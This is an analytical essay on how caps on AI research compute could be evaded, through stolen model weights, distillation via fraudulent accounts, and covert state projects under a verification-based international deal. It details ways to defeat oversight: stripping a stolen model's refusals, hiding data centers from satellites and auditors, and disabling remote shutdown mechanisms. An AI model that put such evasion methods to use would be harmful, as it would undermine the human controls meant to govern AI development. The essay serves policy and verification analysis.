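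The critics have a stronger case against a cap that lasts into the 2030s. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China greatly expands its memory production and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would still be far less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But if the coalition had stopped buying chips at the end of 2026, with a stock of 45 million H100e, Huawei could match that stock in about three years.

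## Stolen weights in state-controlled data centers

China's chips would do more for AI research if better models ran on them. A government that did not want to wait for its own developers could try to steal an American model's weights and run them in data centers that no foreign regulator can enter. As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have stolen a leading closed model's weights. If a country outside a cap did so, it could use automated researchers as good as the best that capped companies had built.

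### What a copy of the weights provides

Someone who has a model's weights needs only enough chips for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, to use them, according to the American research organization RAND (2024). Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of the training run.

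A stolen copy of a model is as capable as the original. The developer can close a customer's account, watch for misuse, block some requests and hide the model's detailed reasoning, but none of these measures work when the model runs on someone else's computers. The thief could also train the copy further to improve it and to weaken the refusals the developer trained into it.

Stolen weights don't include the training data, the training code or the knowledge of the staff who fixed problems during training. A thief would need all of these, or substitutes for them, to build the next model. Stealing a model also doesn't provide the chips to run it.

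### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes such a theft in detail. It is fiction, but its footnotes give the numbers behind the plot, so readers can check the argument.

In January 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. It does not release the model and uses it mainly for its own research. In February, Chinese intelligence steals the weights. OpenBrain notices almost immediately, but too late to stop the theft.

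The weights go to DeepCent, an invented company that leads a state-run merger of China's AI projects. DeepCent has about 2 million H100e at one heavily guarded site, about half of OpenBrain's computing power. Its chips are also worse on average and of several types, which makes them harder to use together, though Agent-2 helps fix most of these problems within about a month. The fictional site is about 16 times as large as the real one in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may be using, so the scenario assumes that China concentrates its chips far more than it is known to have done.

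The scenario does not give DeepCent's pace before the theft, so we assume its own models made research 50% faster, as OpenBrain's had a year earlier. In the production function from the earlier sections, a project with half as many chips as another and equally good models goes half as fast. The table gives each pace as a multiple of OpenBrain's pace without AI help.

| | OpenBrain | DeepCent before the theft | DeepCent after the theft |
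|---|---|---|---|
| Pace without AI help | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speedup from AI | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Pace of research | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The theft doubles DeepCent's pace. The two companies now have equally good models, but OpenBrain is still twice as fast because it has more chips.

DeepCent then falls behind again. If a thief's pace is a fraction *s* of the leader's, and both paces stay constant, the thief is (1 − *s*) × *t* months behind after *t* months. At half the leader's pace, DeepCent would be three months behind by August. In the scenario it is two months behind, which is plausible because a spy has been passing on OpenBrain's research secrets. By then OpenBrain's better models speed up its research 25-fold, while DeepCent's models give it a tenfold speedup. OpenBrain has also tightened its security and the last spy has been caught, so DeepCent has to train its own models from then on.

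The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long a theft would help a real Chinese developer. A developer that had a tenth of the leader's computing power and was eight months behind before the theft would be eight months behind again about nine months after it. The gap would probably stop growing around then, because Chinese developers already stay roughly eight months behind by learning from American models and methods.

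A theft would matter more if the stolen model could do all the research itself. If experiments are not a hard bottleneck, Forethought's formulas imply that a stage of the software explosion that took the leader a year would take 18 to 21 months for a thief with half the leader's chips and four to six years for a project with a tenth of them. If *r* is above 1, a state with DeepCent's resources could therefore sustain a software explosion from a stolen model, but a small project would progress too slowly to compete with an uncapped leader.

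Kokotajlo and colleagues think events could plausibly unfold up to five times slower or faster than in the scenario, and they are much less sure about 2027 than about the years before it. Their estimate that DeepCent progresses half as fast rests mainly on their view that computing power limits research. If research depends less on computing-intensive experiments than they think, a thief with few chips would do better than they estimate.

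### How well developers can protect their models

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could be expected to stop at each. The table lists those attackers' resources.

| Level | Attacker | Budget up to | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers without a specific target | $10,000 | Several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | About 10 people for several months |
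| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | $10 million | About 100 people for a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | About 1,000 people for several years |

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) counted a company as meeting a level if it had a 95% chance of preventing an attacker at that level from stealing its best model within two months. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, largely because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights. He thought Google might be at level 3. These were an outsider's estimates. Dean expected companies to improve their security in 2026, when their models would become more valuable.

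Companies' own statements are harder to compare with RAND's scale. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the stricter standard it was adopting should stop most non-state attackers, but did not promise that it would stop the most sophisticated states. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered American companies "far from" secure against states. Outsiders can't easily check such judgments because, as RAND points out, companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defenses.

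Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on AI security and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. Most respondents also thought level 5 would require government help. People who attend such workshops are probably more worried than average, but they also know more about the defenses than most people.

In 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a top model of its time, and arguably a second. The first was Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases, people who had received the model legitimately seem to have passed it on, without anyone breaking into the developer's servers.

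No theft is known to have happened since then, but that is only weak evidence that there were none. A thief would have good reason to stay quiet, and a company might not notice the theft or might keep it secret. In Dean's forecast, even the US government takes up to a month to learn that Agent-2 was stolen.

Research secrets are easier to steal than weights. A later RAND report explains that the secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, while a company can keep weights in a few guarded places. Dean assumes that a leading company's most important discoveries from one month would fit in 10 kilobytes, a few pages of text, while the weights would take up about 2 terabytes, 200 million times as much. In one major case, prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing files about the company's AI data centers, and a jury convicted him in January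 2026.

Secrets and weights are worth more together because a state with both could use the stolen model immediately while it trained a successor. The weights alone would soon be out of date, and a state with only the secrets would still have to pay for the training.

### Distillation as a weaker substitute

A developer that cannot steal a model can still collect its answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation is less useful than theft because the developer gets examples of what the model can do instead of the model itself. The developer still needs a good model of its own and chips to train it, and the owner of the stronger model can block the developer's accounts.

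Anthropic bars companies in China from using its Claude models, and it has made the most detailed accusations of distillation. The table lists the main figures from those accusations. An exchange is one request and the model's response.

| Accusation | Accused | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Not given | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million |
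| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The second is from a letter to two senators, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The last two are from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers in all. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The averages are about 640,000 exchanges a day in the first period and 1.6 million in the second. Alibaba may have increased its collection over time, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

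The US government made similar accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. But they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025, although neither was released until later that year. This looks like careless editing and does not refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the specifics.

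China rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson called them "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to its own efforts (Associated Press, *China hits back at U.S. claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The three companies that Anthropic accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported on the case.

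The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the accusation that the companies used fake accounts to get around Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic is well placed to count the traffic because it can see it. Identifying who was behind the accounts is harder, and outsiders have not seen all the evidence. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the dispute. It has asked the government to help protect its models, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well the company can defend its lead as it prepares to go public.

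How much distillation helps is also uncertain. Anthropic found that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and work as an agent, with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. The gains can spread to subjects that hardly appear in the exchanges. But the US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and K3 still did far worse than the top American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's safeguards may have kept the most useful examples of hacking out of the data, so K3 could be closer to the American models in other subjects.

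A foreign developer can also have an American model do some of its research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and to work on designing new models. Like research on rented chips, this work could count toward a 70% minimum for outside customers.

### How a cap changes the value of theft

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill or steal and fewer new algorithms to take. It estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months but that much of China's progress depends on American models and discoveries. If American companies race to superhuman AI with weak security, China might have it immediately afterward. If they slow down and improve their security first, the United States could have a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives.

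But a cap also keeps each model at the frontier for longer, which gives a thief more time to steal it and use it before it is out of date. RAND's level 4 describes operations that take a year. A thief who needs that long will often end up with an old model if the developer replaces its best one every three months. If a cap stretches that interval to a year, the stolen model may still be the developer's best when the operation succeeds.

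Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the current model at the end of each month and has to start again whenever a new model replaces it. The 5% is made up, but the comparison shows how much the time between replacements matters.

| Monthly chance of theft | Best model replaced every | Expected time per year with a stolen copy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 0.6 months |
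| 5% | 12 months | 2.8 months |
| 1% | 12 months | 0.6 months |

With the longer interval, the thief has the best model for nearly five times as long. Better security would have to cut the monthly chance of theft to about a fifth of its original level to cancel this effect. The calculation doesn't include the AI Futures Project's main point, which is that the slower developer's models would also be less capable.

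A cap might also affect when a state decides to steal a model. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards, so they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model. If a cap delayed the next model by a year, waiting would be less attractive.

The cap's largest effect would be on the number of chips doing research. In the scenario, DeepCent trails after the theft because OpenBrain has twice as many chips, but a cap on OpenBrain alone would reverse that advantage. Suppose that without a cap, both companies use 64% of their chips for capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. OpenBrain would then have 2.6 million H100e doing research and DeepCent 1.3 million. A 15% cap would reduce OpenBrain's number to 600,000, and a 5% cap would reduce it to 200,000. DeepCent would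 have equally good models and two to six times as much computing for research, so it would probably overtake OpenBrain within months.

Limits on the age of models have a different weakness. If a company may use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research, a thief who steals its newest model can use it for that research immediately and would then have better automated researchers than the company. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would create the same problem for a shorter time.

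Some caps would also make distillation easier. The AI Futures Project expects an age limit to lead companies to release models to the public before using them for their own research. It considers this good for society, but earlier release would also give foreign developers earlier access to the best model's answers. Restricting access seems to work better. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts on its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. But companies that had to devote most of their computing to customers would have less reason to restrict their best models.

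A government that wants to cap research at home therefore has good reason to start improving security first. Dean estimates that going from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year, even if the government made it a top priority. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to delay the intelligence explosion by the same amount of time, so security work that began only when the cap did would take up the whole delay.

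## A covert national project under an international agreement

An agreement between the United States and China would bring China's chips under a cap, but either government could sign it and continue AI research in secret. The most detailed plan for such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course the group recommends rather than predicts. The group claims that about 99% of the world's AI computing is in large data centers that governments can declare, and that a covert project on the remaining chips could not keep pace.

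### How the deal would work

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes how the two sides would check on each other. They would first take joint control of new chips, and auditors would follow each one from the factory to a licensed buyer. The governments would then track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's machines.

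Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, and there would be no world regulator, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarized an interview with Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario. AI companies would have to publish their research, but customers' conversations would stay private. The two governments would raise the limit on capabilities together until the mid-2030s. They would then pause at AI that outperforms top human experts and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe.

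By then the legal models would be excellent AI researchers, so the plan needs something like an inference cap. Monitors would watch what the models were working on, and the authors think it would be very hard for a secret project to use the legal models undetected. The project would instead have to run its own models on hidden chips.

The deal also relies on a threat, which Davidson describes in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other government to keep working. If either government caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

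### Where the 99% comes from

The 99% appears to follow from an estimate of how much China could hide. The AI Futures Project assumed that Beijing starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. It estimated that Beijing could then hide 0.1% to 1.4% (80% range) of the world's AI computing without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75% of the about 200 million H100e that exist at the start of 2029 in the scenario. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments could trace 98.5% of chips, which is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

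This is a forecast for the end of the decade and would not hold today. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's total at the time. The same amount would be only 0.3% of a world stock of 200 million. The 99% figure therefore depends on the world's stock growing much faster than the hidden part of it. If 3% of the stock were still hidden in 2029, that would be 6 million H100e, four times the median.

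That is probably too pessimistic, because many smuggled chips are in commercial data centers that Beijing could declare. But an early deal would start from a worse position. At the end of 2026, the chips smuggled by 2025 would alone make up 1.3% of the world's total of about 50 million H100e.

In the scenario branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median. That is enough for 12,500 daily allotments of 40 H100e each.

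### Following chips from the factory

Chip accounting should work well for new chips, because auditors can count what leaves a small number of factories. For older chips, investigators can start from the customer records of Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, or compare the trade records of exporting and importing countries. Epoch AI made this comparison for Malaysia and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference paid for AI servers at the average price in the Super Micro case, it bought about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

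Anyone can now compare customs records at little cost, but the method works only if Chinese officials record what arrives. They had no strong reason to hide these servers, but a government with a secret project could tell customs to leave its shipments out of the records.

Customs records also omit chips that never cross a border. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies have made twice as much computing power as smugglers have brought in. Foreign auditors could count what Chinese factories produced after the auditors arrived, but they would have to rely on the factories' own records for earlier production. A government that expected a deal could set chips aside before the auditors came.

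### Power, heat and satellite images

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so inspectors can look for the power use or the heat. By the usual rule of thumb, 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts, so a project with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s would draw 500 megawatts, or perhaps half that with more efficient chips. A grid operator would notice such a load, but the operator might answer to the government that is hiding the project.

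The scenario's covert project is under a hydroelectric dam. This is a good hiding place because the dam can supply power without using the public grid, and the river can carry away the heat. An old steelworks would also work, since it already has a large power connection and nobody would be surprised that it gives off heat.

To keep each site below the roughly 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably detect, the project would have to split its chips among at least 50 sites. That would hardly slow its automated researchers, but each site would need staff and supplies, which would make the project easier to detect by other methods.

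Analysts can already use satellite images to follow ordinary data centers, such as Huawei's in Horinger, but Huawei was not trying to hide it. A satellite image of a dam or a steelworks does not show what is in the basement. No published test has measured how often analysts would find a data center that a government had disguised.

### Inspections

Inside a declared data center, auditors would rely mostly on monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten estimates that this equipment is one to two years from being ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first installations would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

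In one design, a device copies the data entering and leaving a rack of chips, and a separate computer repeats a random sample of the rack's work and compares the answers. If the computer repeats one calculation in a thousand, a cheater who falsifies a thousand calculations has a 37% chance of escaping detection. With 10,000 false calculations, the chance falls below one in 20,000. A small computer can therefore detect large violations, though the auditors may learn a company's secrets.

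Another design regularly wipes a rack's memory, so that a model in secret training would lose its progress. The engineering is still rough. In a first test by the company Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

Much of this equipment is meant to distinguish training from inference. An inference cap would also require a person or another AI system to read the model's work, because a rack running an approved model exactly as declared could be used to answer customers or to design the model's successor.

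A covert project could also use declared chips to supplement its hidden ones. In reinforcement learning, for example, declared chips could generate the model's attempts at practice problems, which would look like ordinary inference, while a much smaller hidden cluster updated the weights. The project would then be able to do more training than its hidden chips alone would allow, unless monitors also checked what the practice problems were for.

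*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) is fairly optimistic about verifying international AI agreements. It identifies workable approaches and argues that governments could reduce the costs and security concerns by investing in research now. But equipment installed at declared sites can't detect anything elsewhere. For undeclared sites, inspectors need the right to visit on short notice and a reason to choose a particular building. Short notice matters because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummy equipment.

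### Informers, spies and a Soviet precedent

An informer can reveal a site that no satellite would find, but Rahman rated whistleblower programs as not very effective against states. AI may also make informers rarer, because a project that uses automated researchers needs fewer human ones, so fewer people know enough to expose it.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood analysts with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate. The AI Futures Project expects better lie detectors to help by 2040, but nobody has a reliable one today.

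The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists accepted the Soviet account. The convention had taken effect in 1975, but the West learned the program's real size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

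An AI project of the size in the scenario would be harder to hide than the Soviet program, because half a million H100e need hundreds of megawatts and most of the chips come from a few factories. The convention had no inspections, and a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for medicine. But the Soviet case shows that thousands of people can keep a secret for a long time, and that strong evidence may change nothing while the accused country has an innocent explanation.

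### How fast a hidden project would go

The second claim depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. In a comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors wrote that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing than the leading companies had before the deal. The group also estimates that ten times as much computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Together these give a simple formula:

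covert pace = (covert project's computing ÷ leading company's computing before the deal)^0.7

The exponent is 0.7 because 10^0.7 is about 5. A pace of 1 means normal progress, the speed of the leading company without a deal. With a thirtieth of the computing power, the covert project's pace is 0.09, so it needs about 11 years to make one year of normal progress. The group's own, more detailed model gives a similar estimate of somewhat more than a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten. Forethought's formulas, in which a tenth of the chips makes research four to six times slower, would give 8 to 14 years.

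Plan A slows the legal projects almost as much as the hidden one. Larsen, another of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". That is an average pace of about 0.1, barely faster than the hidden project's 0.09, so the claim that a covert project could not keep up is a close call. The small gap also explains why the authors want to finish within about ten years.

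### How long overtaking takes

If both paces stay constant, the time a hidden project needs to pass the legal ones is:

time to overtake = lead ÷ (covert pace − capped pace)

Suppose the capped companies are ahead by one year of normal progress and move at 0.2 of the normal pace. A covert project moving at 0.5 of the normal pace gains 0.3 years of normal progress on them each year, so it overtakes them after about 3.3 years. A project moving at less than 0.2 of the normal pace never catches up.

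The table repeats this for other caps, still with a one-year lead. Converting paces into chip counts assumes that a leading company had 15 million H100e before the deal, 30 times the 500,000 in the scenario.

| Capped pace | Covert project with 500,000 H100e (pace 0.09) | 1.5 million H100e (pace 0.2) | 5.6 million H100e (pace 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Never | 3.3 years |
| 0.1 | Never | 10 years | 2.5 years |
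| 0.05 | 25 years | 6.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 0 | 11 years | 5 years | 2 years |

A tighter cap makes smaller hidden projects dangerous. To overtake the legal companies within ten years, a hidden project needs about 2.7 million H100e if those companies move at 0.2 of the normal pace, but only 560,000 if they stop completely. Inspectors who enforce a full halt, as under MIRI's draft treaty, would have to find projects about a fifth as large. Plan A has the same problem during its pause in the mid-2030s, when the capped pace drops to zero for several years.

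The 1.5 million in the middle column is the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could hide, before allowing for later detection. In this rough model, such a project would take ten years to overtake legal companies that moved at an average speed of 0.1, and the plan is supposed to take ten years as well. If the factor of 30 refers to the median rather than the 500,000, each project in the table would need three times as many chips, and the second claim would be considerably safer.

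The result is just as sensitive to the lead. A state that had stolen a recent model might start only three months behind, which would shorten the 3.3 years to ten months.

A covert project could also use legal companies' discoveries, because Plan A requires those companies to publish their research. If all legal progress came from published algorithms, a covert project with a pace of 0.09 would gain everything the legal companies gained and add its own work. It would overtake them in about 11 years, however fast they progressed. Plan A therefore aims for most legal progress to come from adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy.

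A small project's main disadvantage is the time it needs, because it has to stay hidden throughout. If other governments had a 10% chance of finding it each year, a project that needed 11 years would have a 31% chance of finishing undetected, compared with 71% for one that needed 3.3 years. The paper estimates a roughly 10% chance that a covert project in its scenario would develop AI better than top human experts by 2040 without being detected.

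The AI Futures Project considered a tighter cap in an exchange with a reader who wanted to destroy chips and chip factories. It answered that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A but might give it a real one under a shutdown, because the hidden project could keep improving its algorithms during years of negotiations. The reader thought spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding the project. He also pointed out that a secretly built AI would have less to seize in a world without huge data centers and robot factories.

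The same reader believed, though he was not sure, that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a small project could run out of chips before it finished. If half its chips failed every five years and it could not replace them, a project that started at a pace of 0.09 would make slightly less than one year of normal progress in total, however long it stayed hidden. Controlling the supply of new chips may therefore hinder a slow project more than searching for its buildings would, but it would hardly affect a project that needs only two or three years.

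### Davidson's objection and the choice between chips and algorithms

Davidson thinks the declared chips may be the bigger danger. Under Plan A, the world's computing grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the plan's rules hold software back. By the group's own rule that ten times the computing makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one would go about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

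In 2040, a government could gain far more by seizing its declared data centers than by hiding chips. China would have about a fifth of the world's computing power, roughly 2,000 times what the whole world had in 2030. The algorithms the deal had banned would be public, so anyone willing to break the deal could use them.

The plan would deter cheating by threatening to destroy the cheater's data centers, but Davidson doubts that this would work. Detection might take days, which could be too long. The cheater could disable the shutdown mechanisms in advance or copy its new model elsewhere before the strike. He worries most that the victim would not dare to strike. Fear of retaliation, which stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff, would here stop the victim from enforcing the deal. To keep the cheater from rebuilding quickly, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories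 and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that an experiment that takes a week still takes a week with 600 times the chips, so a year of progress would not fit into a day. Trammell describes the same limit on parallel work, and it probably rules out Davidson's most extreme numbers. But even an explosion that took a month would leave governments little time to respond.

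Davidson would instead start by banning new chips and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. That would leave much less computing power to seize if the deal collapsed. He admits that this would help covert projects, because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak. Better security would reduce the leaks, and governments could favor algorithms that need very large clusters or specialized hardware that a hidden project would not have.

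Adding chips keeps small hidden projects far behind but makes an open breach of the deal more dangerous, while adding software does the reverse. The AI Futures Project prefers chips for now, mainly because algorithms would spread to covert projects, but it considers the question open. In its discussion of the scenario, one member counted a version that restricts computing and lets algorithms advance among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Davidson is also undecided, but he argues that governments could switch from software to chips later much more easily than they could give up chips they already had.

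### Whether governments would act on what they found

The plan puts a covert Chinese project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that Beijing would not think it worth trying. Some critics doubt that China would lose anything by cheating. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China would win in any case, because the deal slows America. That slowdown is a good reason for China to sign, but China would benefit from it without cheating. A covert project would add only a small chance of victory, and China would risk losing the deal if the project were discovered. Whether that risk deters Beijing depends on what happens after a discovery, which the plan leaves fairly open.

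*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes this gap. The plan explains at length how governments would see each other's computing but has no procedure for deciding how to respond to what they see. If 200,000 chips were missing from an inventory, somebody would have to judge whether this was a clerical error or part of a covert project, and the accused government would surely call it an error. One of the plan's authors replied under the LessWrong copy of the critique that the group had debated how much structure to propose. He thinks even a deal that leaves countries to settle disputes case by case would be much better than the present situation, and he invited critics to suggest something better.

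Friedman argues more broadly, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that the scenario cannot test whether the political change it needs could happen, because it assumes that change. The scenario's authors individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of occurring. The estimate in Kokotajlo's interview is 5–20% for Plan A or something like it.

Such a deal might not last long enough either. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes. According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, nearly five times their estimate of the chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top experts without anyone noticing.

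## How the cases compare, and how software progress changes the comparison

The covert project in *Plan A* has 500,000 H100e, fewer than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It would still threaten a cap more, because a state could devote all its hidden chips to one program, while smuggled chips belong to many owners who mostly want them for other things. The table compares the seven cases on this and other points. Percentages are shares of the world's roughly 50 million H100e at the end of 2026.

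| Case | H100e | Best models available | Concentration | Who can see the chips | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models on home computers | 4,200 from volunteers (0.01%), 275,000 for pay (0.6%) | Small models, about a year behind | One card per home | Nobody, though payments leave a trail | Slow, as people replace old cards |
| Small unregistered clusters | 100,000 (0.2%) | Open models, three to eight months behind | At most 16 H100e per site | Sellers, in part | Possible while loose chips are on sale |
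| Smuggled chips | 900,000 (1.8%) | Chinese developers' own | Many owners, a few of them large | Beijing, if it looks | Probably slower than in 2025 |
| Rented chips | 1.0 million (2%) | Chinese developers' own | Large data centers | Provider and host country | Likely to shrink under the US rule |
| Countries outside a coalition (China) | 3.0 million (6%) | Chinese developers' own | Some sites near or above 100,000 | Beijing, and satellites for large sites | About 1 million a year from Huawei |
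| Stolen weights | None | The leader's best, until it goes out of date | Depends on the thief's chips | Only the thief | None |
| Covert project | 500,000 (1%) | The state's own, or stolen | One site or dozens | The state that hides it | Very little once auditors watch the factories |

Some of these capacities are rough updates of older estimates. The figure for smuggled chips assumes that smuggling in 2026 ran at half its 2025 rate. China's 3.0 million consists of the 900,000 smuggled, the 1.2 million that Chinese companies had made or legally bought by the end of 2025, and the 880,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. It leaves out legal imports in 2026, such as the about 600,000 Nvidia H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. The 100,000 for small clusters is only an example of what about $3.1 billion would buy. The covert project's 500,000 comes from a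 scenario set in 2029, when it would be 0.25% of the world's H100e.

### The research compute of a leading developer

Earlier examples compared these pools with a company that used 100,000 H100e for experiments. The largest American developers have much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100e in December 2025 (90% range: 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind at about 1.58 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million. OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving customers and research, including training, which leaves about 870,000 H100e for research.

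The total is fairly reliable, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to convert this into a number of chips. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's spending, gave 1.64 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The even split is less certain because it comes from press reports.

OpenAI's computing in December 2026 can only be estimated roughly. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested that it would grow about fourfold during the year, to 7 million H100e. OpenAI's planned spending of $50 billion implies a lower total. At $2 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 2.9 million H100e over the year, which is consistent with steady growth from 1.74 million to about 4.4 million. If half still goes to research, research would get 2.2 to 3.5 million.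 The comparisons below use 3 million for research and 6 million in all.

OpenAI is a demanding standard for comparison. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) cites the company's prospectus as showing that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 an hour for each H100e, $10 billion a quarter pays for about 2.3 million H100e. Most of Anthropic's computing budget went to research and training in 2025. If that is still true, research and training now use at least 1.1 million H100e.

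### Researchers and ceilings for each pool

The next table applies the compute-to-researcher conversion and the production function to each pool. It assumes that each pool, like OpenAI's research compute, is split evenly between experiments and automated researchers, and that an allotment (one OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents) takes 40 H100e. It also assumes that compute and labor have equal weight (*a* = 0.5), that experiments are as efficient in the pool as at OpenAI, and that one organization controls the whole pool. The ceilings are multiples of OpenAI's current pace and assume unlimited labor.

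| Pool | Daily allotments | Share of OpenAI's research compute | Ceiling at *ρ* = −0.2 | Ceiling at *ρ* = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' graphics cards | 50 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Small clusters | 1,250 | 3% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Paid graphics cards | 3,400 | 9% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Covert project | 6,250 | 17% | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Smuggled chips | 11,000 | 30% | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Rented chips | 13,000 | 34% | 11 | 1.9 |
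| All chips in China | 38,000 | 100% | 32 | 5.7 |

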